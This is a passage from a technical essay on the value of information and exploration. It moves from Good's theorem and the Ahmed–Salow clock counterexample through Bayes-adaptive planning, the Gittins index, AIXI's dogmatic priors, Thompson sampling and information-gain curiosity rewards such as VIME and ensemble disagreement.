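The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. Ahmed and Salow challenge it in *Don't Look Now* with an unmarked clock. In Ye's smaller version, the clock's only hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial, and the agent thinks all four are equally likely. A glance from across the room rules out only the direction opposite the hand. The agent can buy either of two tickets for $0.60. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even number.

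Before looking, the agent values each ticket at $0.50 and buys neither. If the hand is at 1, a glance leaves 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the agent now values the "even" ticket at about $0.67. It buys the ticket for $0.60 and loses that money because 1 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so the agent knows in advance that looking will cost it $0.60.

An agent that knew the glance had left exactly 4, 1 and 2 as possibilities could infer that the hand was at 1, since no other position leaves those three. Ahmed and Salow suppose that the agent learns that the hand is at 4, 1 or 2, but not that this is all it has learned. Good's proof requires the possible observations to be mutually exclusive, and here they overlap.

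If people could always tell what their evidence is, as one might object, a quick glance would reveal the hand's exact position, which is also hard to believe. Another objection is that an agent cannot act on evidence it does not know it has. Ahmed and Salow answer with the ancient example of Chrysippus's dog, which acts rationally on a belief without knowing that it has one. The dog comes to three paths, smells no quarry on two of them and runs down the third.

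It is also more natural to be most confident in the middle of the range than to spread one's confidence evenly. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but the example still works at a suitable ticket price if each neighboring position gets a probability of more than 25%. They claim only that perception might work like this. That is enough for their argument, because a principle that depends on a disputed theory of perception is not the platitude it appears to be.

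### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think the sound advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Suppose an agent must bet on heads or tails. If it can make its bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, it has four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. Since the first two are its original options, the best of the four is at least as good as the best of those two, by whatever standard the agent uses to rank them.

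The agent does not have to learn anything, because it could program a computer to place the bet according to a fact that the computer can detect and the agent will never know. This advice requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently, so it also holds for risk-avoiding agents.

With the clock, looking makes the bet depend on the hand's position, but in the worst possible way. An agent that could set up the dependence directly would have the machine buy the "odd" ticket at odd positions and the "even" ticket at even ones, and always gain $0.40. In the choice between lotteries, an agent that set its plan in advance would keep the safe lottery whichever ticket it held. The loss comes from leaving the decision to a later self with different preferences.

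Ye argues that more informative evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow whichever available plan looks best in advance. Such an agent could hear about its ticket and still keep the safe lottery. Ann could watch the first flip and still decline to bet, but she doubts that she would keep to that plan. It is also unclear how the agent with the clock could follow a plan based on its evidence without knowing what that evidence is.

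### Paying to stay ignorant

An agent that values information only as a means will therefore sometimes pay to avoid it. The agent with the clock would pay almost $0.60 to have someone cover the dial. An agent rewarded only for information would look, because the glance narrows four equally likely positions to three, a gain of log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The money it then loses does not affect its reward.

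If an agent receives both rewards, its choice depends on the size of the bonus. At $1 per bit, the glance earns $0.42, which is less than the $0.60 it will cost, so the agent still refuses to look. At $2 per bit, the glance earns $0.83, so the agent looks even though it knows it will then buy the losing ticket.

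## Optimal exploration in an unknown environment

So far the agent has made a single choice, with or without gathering information first. In a long series of choices, an agent can often gather information only by acting. For example, a diner has to eat at a new restaurant to find out whether it is good, and gives up a meal at a familiar one to do so. An agent that plans such a series well will sometimes accept less task reward now to learn something that brings more later, even if its reward includes no bonus for learning.

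### Planning through future learning

Suppose an agent has a prior over several possible worlds, which differ in how they respond to its actions or in what they pay. A Bayes-adaptive decision process combines them into one decision problem. Its state has two parts: the physical state *s*, such as where the agent is standing, and the history *h* of everything it has done and observed. If the agent takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in *s*′, its new history *h*′ is the old one with these three items added. The probability of each result is its average over the possible worlds *M*, weighted by the agent's posterior. The highest expected return the agent can get from a state then satisfies

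$$V^*(s,h) = \max_a \sum_M P(M \mid h) \sum_{s',\,r} P(s', r \mid s, a, M)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, V^*(s', h')\,\big]$$

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Its only reward is the task reward. Information enters through *h*′, because an agent that has seen more can choose better from then on, and *V*\*(*s*′, *h*′) already includes the value of those better choices. To solve the equation, the agent has to plan for what it will learn later and how that will change its choices.

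The expected return in the combined process is the agent's return in each possible world while learning about it, averaged over the prior. As Lidayan and colleagues explain, the best policy for the combined process, called Bayes-optimal, is therefore the best learning algorithm for that prior. They trace the formalism to Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959 and to J. J. Martin in 1967, and they credit Michael Duff with treating a learning algorithm as a policy over histories.

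The equation assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and keep maximizing the same expected return, so it does not describe someone like Ann, who doubts that she will.

### The caterpillar

Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed next to a bush. At each step it can eat where it is or crawl to the other plant. A meal on the weed always gives a reward of 21, and crawling in either direction subtracts 5. The first meal on the bush gives 150 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, and every later meal there gives the same reward as the first.

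Eating on the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − γ). The alternative is to check the bush, stay if there is food and crawl back if there is none, which is worth

$$-5 + \gamma\left[\,0.1 \cdot \frac{150}{1-\gamma} + 0.9\left(-5\gamma + \gamma^2\, \frac{21}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

With γ = 0.95, staying is worth 420 and checking is worth 600, so the caterpillar should check, even though it will probably find nothing. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 42 and checking only 13.6, because the better meals would come too late to make up for what the caterpillar loses by making the trip. Checking is better when γ is above about 0.815.

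The average meal on the bush is worth only 15, less than the weed gives, so an agent that plans as if its beliefs will never change stays on the weed. With γ = 0.95, it values moving to the bush for good at 280 and staying on the weed at 420. It overlooks the plan worth 600 because that plan depends on what the caterpillar finds. In Lidayan and colleagues' analysis, many common methods, including Q-learning and policy gradients, behave roughly like this agent.

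Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent's total expected shortfall is the discounted sum of what it loses at each step by not taking the best action. With γ = 0.95, the caterpillar loses about 9 with each extra meal on the weed before the trip. If it never goes, the discounted losses add up to 180, the difference between 600 and 420.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

An agent may be in a good position because of where it is or because of what it knows. Lidayan and colleagues separate the two by asking what the same physical state would be worth to an agent that still had its initial history *h*<sub>0</sub>:

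$$V^*_O(s_t,h_t) = V^*(s_t,h_0), \qquad V^*_I(s_t,h_t) = V^*(s_t,h_t) - V^*(s_t,h_0)$$

They call the first the value of opportunity and the second the value of information. By definition, the two add up to *V*\*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *h<sub>t</sub>*).

Good's theorem is about the value an agent can expect from information before getting it. The second formula measures the value of information the agent already has, which can be negative when the news is bad. Suppose the caterpillar is on the bush and γ = 0.95. Before its first bite, its position is worth 637. If it finds food, its value rises to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If it finds none, its value falls to 394, so the information is worth −243.

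The probability-weighted average of these two figures is about 18, which is positive, as the theorem requires. It is also how much a caterpillar already on the bush should value learning whether there is food before it takes its first bite, since knowing would save it a wasted step whenever the bush was empty.

The decomposition helps sort bonuses by what they stand in for. Bonuses for prediction error or information gain stand in for the value of information, and those for getting closer to a known goal for the value of opportunity. The same paper proves that bonuses of a certain form leave the best policy unchanged.

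### Bandits and the Gittins index

The simplest problems of this kind are bandits, named after slot machines. The physical state never changes, and at each step the agent pulls one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) describes a 1974 theorem by John Gittins and D. M. Jones as perhaps the most powerful result about bandits. If the arms are independent and the agent discounts at a constant rate forever, it can act optimally by calculating a number for each arm separately, now called the Gittins index, and always pulling the arm with the highest index.

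An arm's index is the sure payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the arm first, with the payment still available afterward. If the caterpillar could reach the bush instantly and at no cost, the bush's index would be

$$\frac{15}{1 - 0.9\,\gamma}$$

With γ = 0 the index is 15, the average reward per meal. With γ = 0.5 it is about 27, and with γ = 0.95 about 103, so a patient caterpillar should try the bush before settling for anything that yields less than 103 per meal. Any excess over the average reward comes entirely from the chance to learn, with no separate bonus added.

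### Stopping while still wrong

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects exploration to raise its return, so it may never find the best policy. For example, the caterpillar with γ = 0.5 stays on the weed. Its beliefs never improve, because it learns nothing about the bush by eating there. In one world out of ten, the bush beside it yields 150, but the caterpillar eats meals worth 21 forever.

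Even an agent that does explore can stop too early. Suppose one arm pays 0.5 every time. The other pays 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is either 80% or 20%, with even odds. The agent should begin with the uncertain arm, since both arms have the same average and only this one can teach it anything. Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. The agent should give up once failures outnumber successes by a certain margin, which depends on its discount factor:

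| Discount factor | Margin at which it gives up | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 64 |

After giving up on the other arm, the agent pulls the sure arm forever. It would still accept information about the other arm if getting it didn't reduce its reward, but it expects another pull to lose more immediate reward than the information would add later. With γ = 0.9, it is about 94% sure by then that the other arm is bad, and one more pull would reduce immediate reward by 0.26 on average.

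Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* describes his 1974 result that the seller's problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit, with prices in place of arms. A seller who experiments optimally may settle on the worse price and never discover the mistake, which economists call incomplete learning.

Later work examined how general this is. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) found that, under general conditions, the beliefs of an agent that discounts the future eventually converge, but not necessarily to the truth. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) found that whether the agent ever reaches the highest possible payoff depends on local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness.

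Whether the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists this incomplete learning as a myth, because F. P. Kelly showed in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule leads to complete learning.

More patience usually helps, as it does in the table. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that a Bayes-optimal agent's average loss per step approaches zero as γ approaches 1, whichever world is true. Their theorem covers bandits and more complicated problems, but it requires the prior's density to stay within fixed bounds of a product of Dirichlet distributions, a standard family for beliefs about unknown frequencies.

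They also show that a prior that violates this condition can keep an agent from finding the better arm, however patient it is. In their example, two arms can each give a reward of 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent is 90% sure that arm A always gives 1/2 and arm B always gives 0, and it spreads the other 10% evenly over all the possible reward distributions. In fact, A always gives 1/2 and B always gives 1. The agent pulls A forever, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. It expects that if its pessimistic belief is false, A will eventually give something other than 1/2, so it waits for that instead of risking a pull of B. But A keeps giving 1/2, and the agent becomes ever more certain that B always gives 0.

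The agent gave this exact world zero prior probability, but Fudenberg and He point out that the same thing happens in a range of nearby worlds with positive probability. In these worlds A occasionally gives a different reward, but so rarely that the agent waits through most of the period it cares about.

When many agents learn at once, a mistaken belief can even help sustain itself. In another example from Fudenberg and He, identical commuters choose between two routes. Route B has a known average delay of 1/2. The delay on route A equals the share of commuters who use it, but they initially expect a delay of 3/4 there. If their discount factor is below 1/3, they all take B forever, even though the empty route A would have no delay. As they become more patient, the traffic approaches an even split, at which the two routes have equal delays.

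### AIXI and dogmatic priors

One might hope that an agent with unlimited computing power would avoid such traps if it gave some prior probability to every computable environment. Marcus Hutter introduced an idealized agent of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. It updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes its expected discounted reward.

If such an agent only had to predict a sequence, its choice of prior would matter little, because the same data would arrive whatever it believed. But AIXI's actions determine what data it gets. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily those of actions it never takes. They report that Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails to approach optimal behavior in some computable environments.

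Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, such as always pulling the left lever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range. They add an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would predict under the original prior while it follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after it first departs from π. They give this "hell" environment a weight of 1/2 and scale the original prior down to a total weight of ε/2.

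As long as AIXI follows π, both parts of this prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can ever favor one over the other. AIXI's belief in hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), and departing from π is worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

AIXI therefore follows π whenever the expected reward for doing so exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, it is always 99% sure that deviating from π leads to hell. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

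Such a prior can make AIXI get stuck on any bandit arm with a positive expected reward. If AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same construction works for other Bayesian agents that consider suitable punishing environments possible. It does not work for an agent whose planning horizon grows without limit in environments where it can always get from any state to any other.

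How much this counts against AIXI depends on which priors are reasonable. Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Their theorem shows that considering every computable world is not enough to make an agent explore, but it does not imply that every universal prior is as bad as the dogmatic one.

A prior can also lead to too much exploration. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran approximations of AIXI on a 10-by-10 grid with one reward dispenser. An agent that modeled each square independently kept exploring after it had found the dispenser, because finding it gave no information about the other squares. An agent whose prior allowed only one dispenser could stop looking.

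One repair is to add exploration that does not depend on expected reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a version of AIXI with bursts of exploration, has an average shortfall that approaches zero in every computable environment. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters, since every policy is optimal there. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. But an agent that never tries an action may stay permanently wrong about it.

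### Why exact planning is intractable

The Bellman equation is easy to write down but usually impossible to solve, because the number of histories grows exponentially. With two arms that can each win or lose, there are four possible results per pull and over a trillion possible histories after 20 pulls. The agent can instead track only the number of wins and losses on each arm, which leaves 1,771 combinations, but a robot that learns from camera images has no such shortcut.

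AIXI is even further from being computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that it is not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices. Such programs do exist for agents whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling takes much less computation. The agent draws one world at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the real one, updates on what it sees and draws again. The agent never has to plan for how future observations will change its beliefs, but it keeps trying any policy that might still be the best.

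Suppose the caterpillar uses Thompson sampling and draws a world before each meal on the weed. If γ is above about 0.17, a bush that is sure to have food is worth the trip, so the caterpillar goes there and takes a bite as soon as it draws the world with the better bush. It therefore eventually learns the truth. With a lower γ, it never leaves the weed. With γ = 0.95, its expected return is about 544, compared with 600 for the Bayes-optimal plan. With γ = 0.5, its expected return is about 37, compared with 42 for staying on the weed. Because Thompson sampling chooses each trip by the probability that the bush is better, it can explore too slowly for a patient agent and too much for an impatient one.

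Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling approaches that of the optimal policy in a very general class of environments. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, the total reward it loses grows more slowly than time, so its average loss approaches zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling as one way to ease AIXI's problem with bad priors.

These guarantees concern the long run. On a grid like the one above, Aslanides found that Thompson sampling took much longer to get started than the approximation of AIXI. None of its 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps, because the agent tended to commit to policies that turned out to be irrelevant. Thompson sampling still did better than Q-learning with random exploration.

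### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling never takes an action that is certain not to be the best, even if that action would be very informative. Suppose there are ten levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 on every pull while the others give nothing. There is also a button that gives no reward but reveals which lever does. Pressing the button is never the best action, whichever lever gives the reward, so Thompson sampling never presses it. Instead, it tries the levers one by one, with an average of 4.5 unrewarded pulls before it finds the right one. Pressing the button first would take only one unrewarded step.

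Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed information-directed sampling in 2014 to deal with such cases. Its basic rule is to choose the action with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\Delta(a)^2}{g(a)}$$

Here Δ(*a*) is the expected regret, how much less reward the agent expects from the action than from the best one, and *g*(*a*) is the number of bits the agent expects to learn about which action is best. The full rule also lets the agent choose at random between actions. Pulling a lever has an expected regret of 0.9 and yields about 0.47 bits, for a ratio of about 1.7. Pressing the button has an expected regret of 1 but yields 3.3 bits, for a ratio of 0.3, so the agent presses the button.

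The rule rewards information only if it is about which action is best, so the ledger of old coin flips and the screen of random bits would earn no reward. The basic rule is an approximation because it ignores how long the agent has left to use what it learns. With one step remaining, the agent would still press the button and earn nothing, even though pulling any lever would give it a 10% chance of earning 1.

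## How information-gain rewards are computed

Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best, but most information rewards count information about anything the agent's model covers, whether or not a decision depends on it. The latter differ mainly in what the agent stores and which changes to it they reward.

### Information gain and surprise

Let θ stand for everything fixed that the agent is unsure about, such as which lever pays and what the ledger says. The information gain from an observation *o* is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

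$$IG(o) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(\theta \mid o)}{P(\theta)}$$

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi called this quantity Bayesian surprise in their work on human attention. It is never negative. If the 80% hint points to the left lever, the agent's confidence in that lever rises from 90% to 97%, a gain of 0.058 bits. If the hint points to the right lever, the agent's confidence in the left lever falls to 69%, a gain of 0.237 bits, even though the agent is now less certain.

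The agent expects a "left" hint 74% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.74 × 0.058 + 0.26 × 0.237, or about 0.105 bits. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* traces this average to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who used it in 1956 to compare experiments. There are two equivalent ways to calculate it:

$$\mathbb{E}[IG] = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid o) = H(o) - H(o \mid \theta)$$

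The first is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the world. The second starts from the surprisal of an observation, −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*o*), which is high when the agent thought the observation unlikely. Its average is *H*(*o*). Subtracting *H*(*o* | θ), the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew θ, leaves the information gain. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the same relation for an agent acting over many steps. For the four sources, in bits:

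| Source | Expected surprisal | Expected information gain | Irreducible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: oracle | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| B: 80% hint | 0.827 | 0.105 | 0.722 |
| C: ledger | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D: screen, per random bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent receives a reward of one bit each time it looks at the screen if it is rewarded for surprisal, but it has no reason to look if it is rewarded for information gain.

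### From counting to planning

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, turned information gain into a reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and how often each next state followed. Dividing the second count by the first gives an estimated probability for each next state. After every step the agent updates its counts, and its reward is the amount by which the estimates changed. In the simplest version,

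$$r = \sum_{s'} \left|\,\hat p_{\text{new}}(s') - \hat p_{\text{old}}(s')\,\right|$$

Suppose an action has led twice to one state and twice to another. A fifth try moves the estimated probabilities from 50–50 to 60–40 and earns 0.2, the sum of the two absolute changes. If the first 100 tries had been evenly split, the next one would earn only about 0.01. The other two versions of the reward use the change in the estimates' entropy and the divergence between the new and old estimates. Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, then uses the rewards to lead the agent toward places where its estimates are still changing.

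Storck and colleagues tested this in a world with 100 states and 100 actions. In 99 of the states, one action moved the agent to the next state and the other 99 left it where it was. In the last state, every action led to a random state. A perfect model of this world has an entropy of 460.5 nats, all from the last state. An agent acting at random needed 1.6 billion steps to build a model with 459 nats, while the rewarded agent needed 26 million. The advantage was less than threefold at 170 nats, because the rewarded agent, which used Q-learning, took time to discover where there was something to learn.

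This reward measures changes in estimated frequencies, not changes in a Bayesian agent's beliefs. The first try of an action earns nothing by definition, and later tries earn nothing if the result is always the same. In a fully predictable world, the agent would never earn a reward, even while it still had a map to learn.

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, used a proper posterior and had the agent plan ahead. If *g*(*a* | *h*) is the expected information gain of action *a* after history *h*, the most information the agent can expect from its next τ actions, starting with *a*, is

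$$q_\tau(h,a) = g(a \mid h) + \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\,\max_{a'} q_{\tau-1}(hao,\,a')$$

with *q*<sub>1</sub> = *g*. This is the Bellman equation of the Bayes-adaptive problem with information gain in place of the task reward. An agent that follows it will take an uninformative step to reach somewhere more informative.

It's also just as hard to solve exactly. For worlds with finitely many states, Sun and colleagues have the agent store counts and, at each step, solve an easier problem with the counts held fixed. They prove the error shrinks with the square of the smallest count.

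Under Sun and colleagues' formulas, this reward shrinks as the agent learns. If an agent starts with no idea how a coin is weighted, the first flip gives it an expected 0.28 bits of information about the weighting. After 100 flips, about half of them heads, the next flip gives about 0.007 bits. The total still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of flips, so the researchers use a discount factor when the agent has no fixed lifespan.

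The information gains from successive observations are guaranteed to add up to the overall gain only in expectation. Suppose the agent hears a "right" hint and then an independent "left" one. Its confidence in the left lever falls from 90% to 69% and then returns to 90%. Its beliefs have not changed overall, but it earns 0.237 bits for the first hint and 0.179 for the second. The agent can still plan with such rewards, because before it hears either hint, the expected sum of the two gains equals the expected overall gain.

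### VIME

Counting is impractical for most robots. Splitting each of the 26 dimensions of a simulated walking task into ten intervals would require a table with 10<sup>26</sup> entries. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the table with a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each weight θ<sub>i</sub> has a normal distribution with mean μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub>, rather than the single value it would have in an ordinary network. Together, these distributions are the agent's beliefs about how its environment works.

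Updating such beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule would mean averaging over every possible setting of the weights. VIME instead uses variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. It does this by maximizing

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\text{data} \mid \theta)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]$$

where the first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalizes distance from the prior *p*. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the same divergence as before, usually in nats. Writing φ for all the means and standard deviations, the agent's total reward is

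$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\theta;\phi_{t+1})\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi_t)\big]$$

Because the weights' distributions are independent, the divergence is a sum with one term for each weight:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} + \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} - 1\right] + \ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

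If an observation moves one weight's mean from 0 to 0.5 and reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.8, that weight contributes about 0.17 nats, or 0.24 bits.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and stores the state, action and next state in a memory, which holds 100,000 such transitions in most of the experiments.
2. It estimates how far the new transition alone would move the weights' distributions, using one approximate update in place of full retraining.
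3. It divides this divergence by a median of earlier ones, multiplies it by η and adds it to the task reward.
4. After a batch of steps, usually 5,000, it retrains the network on random samples from memory.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the total rewards.

In the original experiments, Houthooft and colleagues used tasks with very sparse rewards. For example, a car earned a reward of 1 for escaping a valley, and a simulated cheetah earned 1 for running more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached these goals, and a bonus for prediction error helped little. Agents using VIME reached the goals in most runs. A wide range of values of η worked on the car task, but a very high η made the agent put exploring ahead of the task, and a very low η made the bonus irrelevant. An easy pole-balancing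 task did not require better exploration.

Treating the weights as independent is convenient but crude. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's independent posterior with one that allows correlations between weights, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks tested. *VASE* (2019) notes that VIME is also slow, because each reward requires a forward and a backward pass through the Bayesian network.

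### Prediction error

A prediction-error reward needs only one ordinary network *f*. The agent predicts the next state, observes the real one, and earns the squared difference:

$$r = \lVert f(s,a) - s' \rVert^2$$

The network then trains on the same transition. If we model its errors as normally distributed with a fixed variance, this reward equals the surprisal up to a constant and a scale factor, so it includes the irreducible noise. For example, the best prediction of a random bit is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 no matter how many bits the agent has seen.

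Surprisal is attractive as a reward because it takes less compute than information gain. *VASE* reports that in experiments by Joshua Achiam and Shankar Sastry, a surprisal reward ran faster than VIME but did not perform as well. For an ideal Bayesian agent in a world without noise, surprisal and information gain have the same expected value, so using surprisal loses nothing in that case.

### Disagreement between models

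Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five ordinary networks to predict the next state. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2$$

Here *K* is the number of networks and *f̄* is their average prediction. The networks should agree where the agent has plenty of data and extrapolate differently elsewhere. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes this variance as an approximation of Bayesian surprise.

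The variance falls with training even when outcomes are noisy, because a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If each of the five networks learned the average of its own sample of bits from the screen, the variance of their predictions would be about 0.002 after 100 bits and 0.00002 after 10,000, while the squared prediction error would stay near 0.25. In Pathak and colleagues' noise experiments, disagreement also fell almost to zero where prediction error stayed high.

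But this requires enough data about the noisy situation, and networks that can learn its average. If the noise keeps producing inputs unlike any the networks have seen, they may keep disagreeing for a long time. The reward can also be too low, because networks that are wrong in the same way produce none. And because the networks predict only averages, the agent gets no reward for learning how widely the outcomes vary.

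The formula contains the predicted next states but not the actual one, so the agent can calculate the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to train a robot arm directly on the gradient of the reward, without trial-and-error reinforcement learning. After 700 training interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained with reinforcement learning on prediction error.

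Later systems use disagreement for planning. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* credits Shyam and colleagues (2019) and Sekar and colleagues (2020) with using ensembles to plan information gathering several steps ahead. In *InDRiVE* (2025), a simulated driving agent learns a model that compresses its observations, and several small networks predict the next compressed state. The bonus is the average variance of their predictions, normalized by subtracting a running mean and then dividing by a running standard deviation.

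If each model in the ensemble gives a full probability distribution *p<sub>k</sub>*, the agent can estimate the expected information gain itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[IG] \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

Suppose the left lever pays in nine of ten models and the right lever pays in the other. For the 80% hint, the models' average prediction gives "left" a probability of 74%, which has an entropy of 0.827 bits. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the difference is 0.105 bits, as before. For the screen, every model predicts even odds, so the difference is 0. Without the second term, the reward would measure total predictive uncertainty, and the screen's noise would be rewarded again.

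### Does the bonus fade?

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that the information gain from a transition approaches zero as the agent collects more data, provided its prior does not exclude the true dynamics and some technical conditions hold. Each policy's value then approaches its value under the task reward alone.

This may take a very long time. For one common kind of model, the bound in the paper shrinks as

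$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where *n* is the number of transitions, *d* the number of dimensions of the states and actions together, and α the smoothness of the dynamics. With α = 1, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about four million times as much in 20. The bonus itself may shrink faster.

The proof also concerns the raw information gain, whereas VIME and *InDRiVE* rescale their bonuses by recent values. When there is little left to learn, small differences before rescaling can still become large differences in reward. Houthooft and colleagues argue that rescaling has the same effect as using the divergence directly, because the variance of the divergences approaches zero once the network has learned the environment. But dividing by a shrinking median magnifies whatever variance remains.

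The same paper tests the ensemble formula on a version of the car task with noise that was stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. The agent planned by imagining ten trajectories of 100 steps each. It reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs when rewarded for expected information gain, and in 8 of 20 when rewarded for total predictive uncertainty. When the noise was the same everywhere, it succeeded in 17 and 10 runs, respectively, while agents that received either bonus only after acting, without planning, never reached the goal. In a separate set of mazes, planning without a bonus did not help much.

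### Rewards from in-context learning

Most of these methods have to update a model to find out what the agent has learned. Sequence models such as transformers can also learn in context, using earlier observations in their input to improve their predictions without changing their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether such a model could supply information-gain rewards from its predictions alone.

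They compare surprisal with two other rewards. The first is an older measure of learning progress, the increase in the log probability of an observation once the model has learned from it:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \log P(o_t \text{ again} \mid \text{history},\, o_t) - \log P(o_t \mid \text{history})$$

The second is new. The program hides one observation from the model and measures how much worse the model predicts everything that came later:

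$$r_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{t' > t} \big[\log P(o_{t'} \mid \text{history}) - \log P(o_{t'} \mid \text{history without } o_t)\big]$$

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that if each result depends only on the agent's action and on fixed facts, the expected information gain lies between the learning-progress reward and the masking reward. For the 80% hint, the learning-progress reward averages 0.208 bits, about twice the true information gain of 0.105 bits. If the agent will hear only one more independent hint, the masking reward averages 0.019 bits. This average approaches 0.105 bits as the number of later hints grows, because together they eventually reveal which lever pays.

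The method fails when one observation can influence the next. Suppose the screen shows each random bit for two steps. Seeing a bit the first time lets the model predict the second perfectly, so the masking reward is 1 bit, although the agent has learned nothing about the fixed world. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from finitely many of the model's predictions can match the expected information gain in every environment where observations can influence later ones.

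Their experiments covered only the easier kind. In the first, an agent chose where to measure an unknown surface, and the measurements were noisier on some squares of a checkerboard than on others. The second was the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the third, Alchemy, the agent combined any of 108 stones with any of six potions to discover the rules by which potions transform stones. Each time, the researchers trained a transformer on random play, froze it, and trained a separate policy on the rewards it supplied.

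In ordinary Mastermind, which has no noise, all three rewards did about as well as training directly on a score for learning the code. On the noisy surface, the masking and learning-progress rewards again matched direct training. The policy trained on surprisal got worse at learning the surface as its reward rose, and ended up doing worse than random choice. It also did worse than random choice in versions of Mastermind and Alchemy in which one secretly chosen color or stone gave scrambled results.

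The proofs assume that the model's predictions are exactly Bayesian. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that the predictions of large general-purpose models are often far from Bayesian, and that a model trained on random play may predict badly once a policy starts choosing more informative actions. Their program calculates the rewards only after an episode ends, so it is not yet suited to an agent that must learn continuously in a single lifetime.

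## Information gain as the value of information in a forecasting problem

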